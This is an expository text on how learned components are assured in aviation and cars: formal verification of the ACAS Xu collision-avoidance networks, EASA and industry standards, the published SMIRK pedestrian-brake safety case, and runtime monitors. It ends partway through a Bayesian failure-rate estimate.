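For large aircraft, authorities set a tolerable failure rate based on the worst effect a failure could have. The severity of that effect also determines how strict the requirements on software developers are.

| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
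| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D |

No feasible amount of testing can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. Earlier versions of the collision-avoidance logic went through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if these had been independent samples of real traffic and none had gone wrong, they would only support a claim that the failure probability is below about one in 500,000 per encounter.

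As in IEC 61508, the rates apply to hardware, while software must meet the process requirements in DO-178C, the aviation software standard (published in Europe as ED-12C). Developers must break each requirement down until a programmer can write code for it, and must be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also measure which parts of the code their tests exercise. Under the strictest rule, which applies to Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

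A neural network can pass the coverage check without anyone learning much about it. The program that runs it is a short loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and a few inputs may exercise all of it. The network's parameters, about 13,000 for each ACAS Xu network, determine its behaviour, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement. The lookup table is also too large to read through, but each entry is the score of one advisory in one situation, which an engineer can recompute.

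### Writing a property as constraints

A property must be stated precisely before it can be proved. The first of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft using the network. The score for "clear of conflict" should be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least about 55,900 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second.

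The solver searches for an input that meets the input constraints but produces a score above 1,500, which would violate the property. If it finds one, the property is false and the input is a counterexample. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved the property for all of the infinitely many situations that the constraints cover.

Most of the network is easy to handle because each unit starts by computing a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and the simplex algorithm, which dates from the 1940s, can solve large systems of such linear equations and inequalities. The next step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is harder. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its output is max(0, *u*) for a sum *u*. The equations are linear only once each unit is fixed as either active (passing on its sum) or inactive (outputting zero). With 300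 units per network, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Reluplex avoids trying every combination of active and inactive units. It gives each unit two variables, one for the sum before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs the violations one by one. The solver splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit active and one with it inactive, only after that unit has needed repair five times.

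### A network with two units

The paper's example has one input *x*, two hidden units and one output *y*. The first unit receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and *y* is the sum of their outputs. By the paper's equations, the network computes the absolute value of *x*, although Katz and colleagues describe the output as always equal to the input.

Suppose the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every variable at zero.

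| Step | *x* | Unit 1, before / after | Unit 2, before / after | *y* | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | *y* is too small |
| Raise *y* | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | *y* is not the sum of the units |
| Raise unit 1's output | 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | Unit 1 breaks the ReLU rule |
| Raise unit 1's sum | 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | Unit 1's sum is not *x* |
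| Raise *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | Unit 2's sum is not −*x* |
| Lower unit 2's sum | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.5 / 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is yes, with *x* = 0.5, and the solver never had to split.

Proving that something cannot happen is usually harder. Let *x* range from −1 to 1, and suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. Each unit's output can be as high as 1, so adding the two limits only shows that *y* is at most 2. This bound is too loose because the units are never both at their maximum. The solver can tighten it by splitting on the first unit. If that unit is active, *x* is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, *x* is at most 0, so *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows a violation, so the property is proved.

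One split settled both units here, although two units have four possible combinations. Similarly, in the aircraft networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

Newer verifiers can often avoid that split. Between −1 and 1, the curve max(0, *u*) never rises above the straight line (*u* + 1)/2. The first unit's output is therefore at most (*x* + 1)/2 and the second's at most (−*x* + 1)/2. When these bounds are added, the *x* terms cancel, leaving 1. The verifier replaces each ReLU with a line that still depends on *x*, then uses these lines to calculate a bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem and tries again.

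### Why no method is fast for every network

Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. To show that it is NP-hard, they converted 3-SAT, a logic problem already known to be NP-complete, into a question about a neural network.

The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. A condition with parts *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ then becomes

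1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds up the conditions. With *n* conditions, asking whether the output can reach *n* is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast for every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can.

The published proof contains a mistake. Network inputs can be fractions, and the extra units meant to exclude them accept an input of one half. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs the proof. One expression that works is *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends.

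NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out proofs about particular networks. However, it means a slightly larger network may take far longer to verify, and a manufacturer cannot know beforehand whether a proof will finish.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

The best general-purpose solver tested solved only three of eight simple test problems on these networks, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, but the ten real properties took much longer.

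| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and slow: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 | Both proved for all | 11 hours |
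| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The table leaves out three further properties, all proved for one network each. The slowest took 50 hours.

The counterexamples to the two refuted properties called for different corrections. The developers decided that the behaviour of the 35 networks was acceptable, so the property needed correcting. These networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may rate "clear of conflict" worst if they have just advised a turn. The other counterexample exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

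### Verifiers since 2017

The same properties are now a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools solved all 186 combinations of property and network within the time limit of 116 seconds each, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. For the first property, Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network, while the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, typically took about two seconds. The speedup comes partly from graphics processors but probably mostly from better algorithms. These tools only have to determine whether a violation exists. Calculating what share of the inputs violate a property is harder, which is why the exact algorithm in the comparison with RoMA ran out of time on ACAS Xu networks.

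Verifiers can also handle far larger networks than they could in 2017, though less reliably. These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, very small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
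| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a neural network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. Some VGGNet-16 tasks allow changes to only one pixel, which keeps most of the network's units fixed. The benchmarks for small photographs exclude tasks that a basic method could already prove.

A verifier is also software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

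These counts may miss some errors. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, which can be very hard to find. On a benchmark of 200 tasks for vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Either ACT is exceptionally good at this kind of network or some of its proofs are wrong, and the scoring doesn't show which. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of having tools produce proofs that a separate program can check, which an aviation authority would have good reason to require.

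### Rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so subtracting 100 million afterwards leaves 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding error can break a verifier's guarantee. They found small changes to images certified as robust that still altered the network's answer when it ran. Reluplex has the same weakness. It measured its accumulated rounding error and restarted from the original equations when the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

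One remedy is to include rounding in the proof. PyRAT, one of the three tools that solved every ACAS Xu task, can do this on ordinary processors. A maker can also prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. The problem therefore seems manageable for a small network on a known processor, but the proof then applies only to that processor and software version.

### What a proof leaves out

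Unlike a test, a proof covers every input in its input range, however rare. It therefore remains valid if the distribution of inputs shifts, for example when the aircraft moves to busier airspace, as long as the inputs stay within that range.

But a proof covers only the properties someone specified. Ten sensible properties are not a complete specification of collision avoidance. Proving them also doesn't show that an aircraft following the network's advice will avoid a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give advice that is right for the reported distance but wrong for the actual one.

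Properties are harder to specify for networks that process camera images. The ACAS Xu networks take distance and speed as inputs, so "the intruder is near" is a simple inequality. A person detector takes pixel values, and nobody can write inequalities on those for "this image shows a pedestrian", which would largely remove the need for a learned detector.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an image if no change of at most δ to any pixel alters its answer. Local robustness is useful against noise and tampering but, like a RoMA score, does not show that the answer is right.

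Each robustness proof covers one image, so a maker can only estimate from a sample how often a network would be both correct and provably robust on new images. For one of the competition's benchmarks, Kaulen trained image classifiers specifically to make proofs easier. The best network classified 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly and was both correct and provably robust on 66 per cent, for changes of less than one per cent of the brightness range. When the allowed change was four times as large, the best figure was 35.5 per cent.

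### Keeping the table where the proof fails

Unlike a pedestrian detector, ACAS Xu has a reference answer for every situation, stored in a table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid design in which the aircraft uses the network only where engineers have proved that it agrees with the table, and uses the table everywhere else.

To build such a system, engineers can divide the inputs into small boxes, each covering a range of distances, angles and speeds. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network will choose only advisories that are acceptable according to the table. The engineers delete the parts of the table for which this succeeds and keep the parts for which the verifier fails or runs out of time. A short conventional program checks which box the aircraft is in and uses the table if that part was kept, or the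 network otherwise. If the proofs covered 95 per cent of a 2 GB table, for example, about 100 MB would remain.

This approach answers several objections. "Agree with the table" is a complete specification, so the network now has a requirement that engineers can trace and check. A counterexample no longer makes the project fail, because handling it only takes some memory. An unfinished proof does no harm either, so NP-completeness is much less of a problem.

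The design inherits any mistakes in the table, and its developers must define what counts as agreement with the table for inputs that fall between its grid points. More importantly, it works only for networks that compress something engineers already trust. It is therefore a convincing solution for ACAS Xu and for similar tables in engine or flight control, but it does not help with components that process images or sound.

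### Learning assurance and generalisation bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants a route for components that have no such reference, and calls its approach learning assurance. Because no one can trace a parameter to a requirement, learning assurance covers the data and the training process instead. Developers write requirements for the data, check that it represents the operational design domain, record how they trained the model, and verify the model after training and again on the aircraft's hardware. In a paper for an aviation conference, EASA (2026) asks whether the model performs its intended function with adequate performance, generalisation and robustness.

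Generalisation means performing as well on new inputs as on the training data. EASA's guidance asks for generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse the network can do. In a simple version, the developer chooses among *M* possible networks using *n* independent examples. Then, with confidence 1 − δ (δ here is a probability, not a change to a pixel), the true error rate of the chosen network exceeds its training error by at most

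√((ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

The term ln *M* grows with the number of candidates, because having more of them makes it more likely that one fits the examples by luck.

If each of the 13,000 parameters in an ACAS Xu network takes up 32 bits, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and ln *M* is about 288,000. To limit the gap to one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need about 1.4 billion training examples. With a fresh test set, the network is already fixed, so *M* is 1 and, by the same formula, the developer would need only 15,000 examples.

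Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but the basic comparison shows why a good independent test is usually more informative than a bound calculated from the training data. Neither can establish a failure rate close to one in a billion, and neither gives any guarantee under distribution shift.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting its objectives on data, generalisation and robustness. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use.

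### Rules and standards in late 2026

Article 108 of the AI Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139, so that future aviation rules must take account of the requirements for high-risk AI. The EU's Omnibus amended that regulation again in July 2026. Avionics makers therefore have to look to EASA for the detailed rules.

EASA published the first draft of these, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It is a generic framework, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards such requirements, so makers probably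 cannot rely on final rules yet.

The agency also classifies AI by how much it involves people. Level 1 AI assists them, level 2 AI acts under their oversight, and level 3 AI may act with little or no human intervention. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, and accepted comments until 12 August. An unmanned aircraft that turns by itself to avoid a collision would be at level 2 or 3, depending on how closely a remote pilot supervises it.

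These levels are separate from the software levels A to D, which keep learned components out of the most critical functions. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA expected to restrict learned components at levels A and B until there was more experience with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the 2025 proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems.

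A network that could steer one aircraft into another would probably belong at level A or B. The hybrid design would not automatically be exempt from the restriction, because the network still acts alone in the proved regions. But it would give the maker a much better argument for an exception than a test result would.

The industry standard that should supply the missing detail is also late. Since 2019 a joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been writing the standard, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983, to guide the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still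 listed it as under development. It does not seem to have been published since.

The standard will need supplements even after it is finished. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work programme, lists supporting information and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, both due in June 2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has made less progress than EASA towards rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use and which it treats as a different assurance problem. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relies on industry standards such as ARP6983 for much of the technical detail.

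## A published safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake

The proofs that work for ACAS Xu are not available for a camera system that detects pedestrians, so the makers of such systems usually rely on a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) follows common usage in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Suppose a company claims that its emergency brake is safe in daylight. A test in which the brake detected 97 per cent of pedestrians is evidence. In its argument, the company has to explain why 97 per cent is enough and why the test images resemble the roads where people will drive the car.

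Companies seldom publish their safety cases. One of the few complete public examples for a learned component covers SMIRK, a research system from a Swedish project with public and industry funding. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the argument, the test results, the program and 185 GB of images. Although SMIRK was a research prototype, the companies involved worried so much about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

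### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK exists only in a commercial driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. A radar detects objects ahead of the car, and a short program calculates how soon the car would hit them. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the out-of-distribution detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data. A few fixed rules then exclude impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if every check passes, so each check can prevent a false alarm but can also stop the car from braking for a real person.

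The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, by day and in clear weather, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

### From "brake for pedestrians" to numbers

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides the work on a learned component into six stages, with 34 documents, data sets and other items in total. In the first stage, developers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. Borg and colleagues started from a single requirement, that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

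At a workshop, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something other than a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, for example if it causes a rear-end collision, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it.

The second stage turns these hazards into measurable requirements. Within 80 metres, the network must detect at least 93 per cent of pedestrians, place them within 50 cm of their true position, and produce at most one false alarm per 1,000 images. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7 per cent. Repeated misses matter more than a single missed image, so in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the network may miss the pedestrian at most once. The 80-metre range fits the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h travels about 78 metres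 in that time.

The weakest part of the case is its basis for these limits. The 93 per cent is an illustrative figure from the AMLAS guidance, and the team adapted most of the others from earlier research on pedestrian detection. They checked that the figures were workable for SMIRK but did not derive them from a tolerable number of accidents, which Nessler and colleagues would require. AMLAS does not fill this gap, because it treats the acceptable level of risk as an input from the safety work on the whole vehicle.

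### Data, training and independent tests

In the third stage, developers specify what the data must contain and then collect it. AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The team ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scripted scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. They also used five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes, as objects for which the car should not brake. The mix of men, women and children roughly followed Swedish statistics on pedestrian deaths, but the team included a higher share of women to reduce the risk of gender bias.

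The team used three of the figures in the training data, two others in the developers' own tests, and the remaining three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) only in the final verification. This protects well against the leakage that Nessler and colleagues warn about, but it also means that the 208,884 verification images show only three different people. The images are strong evidence of how SMIRK handles different distances and angles, but very weak evidence of how it would handle other people.

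The fourth stage is training. The developers set the network's confidence threshold so that false alarms stayed within the limit on the development data. On their own test data, the false alarm rate was 0.42 per cent, four times the limit, mainly because the network misclassified cones and spheres as pedestrians. Adding the out-of-distribution detector reduced the rate to 0.012 per cent.

In the fifth stage, people who did not develop the model test it on data that the developers have not used. Engineers from one partner company did this for SMIRK, while another company had led the development. The largest position error was 12.8 cm. The other results were:

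| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detection rate, because the team divided by all images, including some without a pedestrian.

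Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the result in the last row exceeds the limit in the specification. The specification allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, and SMIRK had them in 2.3 per cent. That result passes only under the 3 per cent limit used in the test report. Borg and colleagues do not explain why the limits differ.

### The cost of rejecting unfamiliar images

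The out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. SMIRK's version compresses the part of the image around the suspected pedestrian by about 97 per cent. It learned from the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction is above 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake. The team first tried whole images, but the background dominated the result. They also switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

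In the verification, the autoencoder rejected every geometric shape and reduced the false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23. But it also rejected many real pedestrians, which increased the misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Accepting more misses in exchange for less ghost braking can be reasonable, since the driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. The extra misses, however, were very unevenly distributed. This table covers all distances:

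| Who was in the image | Images | Missed by network alone | Missed with out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Any of them, partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where a child fills only a few pixels and the limits do not apply. The missed images of the construction worker are a more serious problem. The autoencoder raised their number from 54 to 2,600, probably because the work clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. Nearly all of these misses happened within 50 metres. Each figure went through the same scenarios and so appears in about 29,000 images at that range. The worker's miss rate there is therefore roughly 9 per cent, above the 7 per cent limit.

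The overall figure of 3.2 per cent does not show this. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the construction worker. AMLAS also requires a log of foreseeable errors. SMIRK's log covers children, people partly outside the picture and objects at close range, but does not mention the worker.

Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, so a single wrong rejection is enough to prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. More images give the network more chances to detect a person, as they did with the forklift, but they also give the autoencoder more chances to wrongly reject that person.

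### Testing the whole brake

In the last stage, deployment, developers install the model in the complete system and test it in realistic scenarios. The team listed six factors, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, with 2,430 possible combinations. They reduced these to 25 scenarios, so that every pair of values should occur together in at least one, and added 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. They then repeated the scenarios with small random changes.

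SMIRK started braking for the pedestrian in every scenario and never braked for a shape. In two of the 25 original scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly reduced the car's speed. Both scenarios count as passed because SMIRK is only required to start braking.

Four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, too few to reveal the weakness found in the image tests. Even if the 50 runs with pedestrians had been a random sample, they would show only that the failure probability was below about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

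### Why the argument does not extend to real roads

The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the network has never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a dog, a letterbox or a poster of a person. Its low false alarm rate would probably rise on a real street. The team also gave all pedestrians the same radar signature, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

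AMLAS requires developers to show that a simulator represents the real environment well enough. Borg and colleagues claim only that SMIRK is safe inside the simulator, so they did not try to show this for a real car. In earlier work, some of them found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in two simulators, so the safety case may not hold even in another simulator. To extend the safety case to night driving or city streets, a developer would have to revise the hazards, collect new data and repeat most of the tests.

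### The car industry's three standards

A carmaker that wanted to sell a brake like SMIRK would work with three standards. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults, such as a memory chip failing or a programmer confusing left and right. The maker needs measures to prevent or control such faults, which become stricter from automotive safety integrity level A to level D. For SMIRK, the standard would cover the radar program, the processor and the software that runs the network.

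ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, for example when the system fails to brake for the construction worker. The maker has to identify situations in which the system's limitations could cause harm, test the known ones and search for unknown ones. The maker may accept the remaining risk only if unknown dangerous situations are sufficiently unlikely. SMIRK's developers followed a draft of this standard before they applied AMLAS.

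*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, fills part of this gap with an AI-specific safety process. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving a component's requirements from sources including the safety requirements allocated to it, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses that appear during operation. It also recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing. A maker may not need all three standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a network that estimates a battery's charge, because that system has no complex sensors.

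The new specification, ISO/PAS 8800, does not settle where the limits come from. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. SMIRK's developers could have followed the specification and still borrowed their 93 per cent figure from an example. According to *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are also incomplete for large language models in cars.

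### Better runtime monitors

SMIRK's autoencoder is a runtime monitor, a program that checks a learned component while it is in use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. One checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, another whether an input resembles the training data, and the third whether the model is likely to be wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the differences with traffic signs. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the training data may contain too few examples of that sign.

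An unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. SMIRK's network almost never missed the construction worker before the autoencoder intervened. Dario and colleagues therefore describe unfamiliarity as, at best, a rough proxy for model errors.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to predict the errors directly. Their monitor compares the internal signals of a person detector with those of a general-purpose image model, and flags images in which the detector has probably missed somebody. They set it to flag 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had missed nobody. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3 per cent of people without the monitor, and 84.5 per cent in the images that the monitor accepted. With three conventional out-of-distribution methods, the figure was at most 65.5 per cent. But on images with rain, snow or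 fog, conditions in which a driver would particularly want the monitor, it was only about three percentage points better than the best of these methods.

Another approach is to have a monitor check the detector's output against fixed rules. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, required a simulated car to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90 per cent of images. In 100 difficult scenarios, the detector broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In the two failures it missed, the detector had classified a person as something else, such as a statue. This is a serious limitation, because the rule covers only people the detector recognises as pedestrians.

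The value of a monitor also depends on what the car does after an alarm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) weighs the safety a monitor adds against the resulting loss of availability. Lost availability is mostly a nuisance in a comfort feature, but it is a safety problem in an emergency brake, because after a rejection SMIRK leaves the braking to a driver who may not have noticed the pedestrian.

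### Confirmation bias and confidence

The main criticism of safety cases is that their authors set out to show that a product is safe, and people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes to reduce this confirmation bias by basing the argument on hazard analyses, in which engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. SMIRK's developers did analyse hazards first. The mismatched limits and the construction worker's results may be oversights, but both appear in the published tables, and a reviewer whose job was to refute the case would probably have objected to them.

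Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes this kind of objection part of the method. Safety case writers must search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and can develop them into complete counter-cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as the worker's miss rate of 9 per cent. An undercutting defeater, such as the use of just three people in the verification images, only weakens the support for a claim. The writers must resolve each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining doubt.

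It is still hard to judge how much confidence a finished case deserves. One measure, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), counts how many of the identified defeaters a case's authors have resolved. But a case with nine of ten defeaters resolved can be worse than one with five of ten resolved, if the one left is fatal. Authors who search less thoroughly will also find fewer defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that their framework therefore leaves practitioners to set a threshold for each decision. This is honest, but it gives an authority little help in deciding whether a case is good enough.

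Independent review is the more practical remedy. AMLAS requires testers to be more independent of the developers when the component is more critical. SMIRK's testers came from a different company but worked on the same project, and the journal's peer reviewers reviewed the safety case. For a real brake, an assessor with access to the data and no stake in the product would be much better.

### Writing and checking safety cases with language models

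SMIRK also shows how much work a safety case takes, even for one component on an empty road. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that people have to fill in and validate AMLAS-style templates by hand, which may not be practical for a vehicle with many learned components.

*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models draft parts of the documentation. Because these models can invent facts, the drafts would draw on a database that links every requirement to its implementation, its test, the resulting evidence and the relevant clause of the standard. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) addresses automatic review, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to check the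 quality of defeaters that language models write.

Language models seem better suited to finding defeaters than to writing the argument itself, because a reviewer can dismiss a mistaken objection in a few minutes, while a mistaken claim could end up in an approved safety case. A model that compared SMIRK's specification with its test report might well have flagged that one allows repeated misses in 1 per cent of sequences and the other in 3 per cent.

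## Estimating a person detector's failure rate in use, situation by situation

A carmaker can test a pedestrian detector on real roads before letting it control anything. In this setup, which engineers call shadow mode, the detector runs in ordinary cars and records what it would have reported, while the driver or an older system does the braking. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the miss causes no harm but still counts as evidence of how often the detector fails.

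In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) describe a method for estimating failure rates from such records. It produces a separate estimate for each kind of situation, such as a rainy night, and tracks how much evidence supports each estimate.

The records are useful only if someone can establish afterwards who was really in front of the car. This is harder for misses than for false alarms because a miss leaves no trace while the system is running (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*). The company has to compare the detector with another sensor or pay people to look through the images. If it relies on another sensor, its count will leave out anyone both missed.

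### One failure probability for every situation

The simplest model treats each encounter with a pedestrian as a coin toss with the same unknown failure probability *p*. Before collecting data, the engineer describes which values of *p* seem plausible with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. This starting curve is the prior, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each failure adds 1 to *a* and each success adds 1 to *b*. After *f* failures and *s* successes, the estimate is therefore

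(*a* + *f*) / (*a* + *b* + *f* + *s*)

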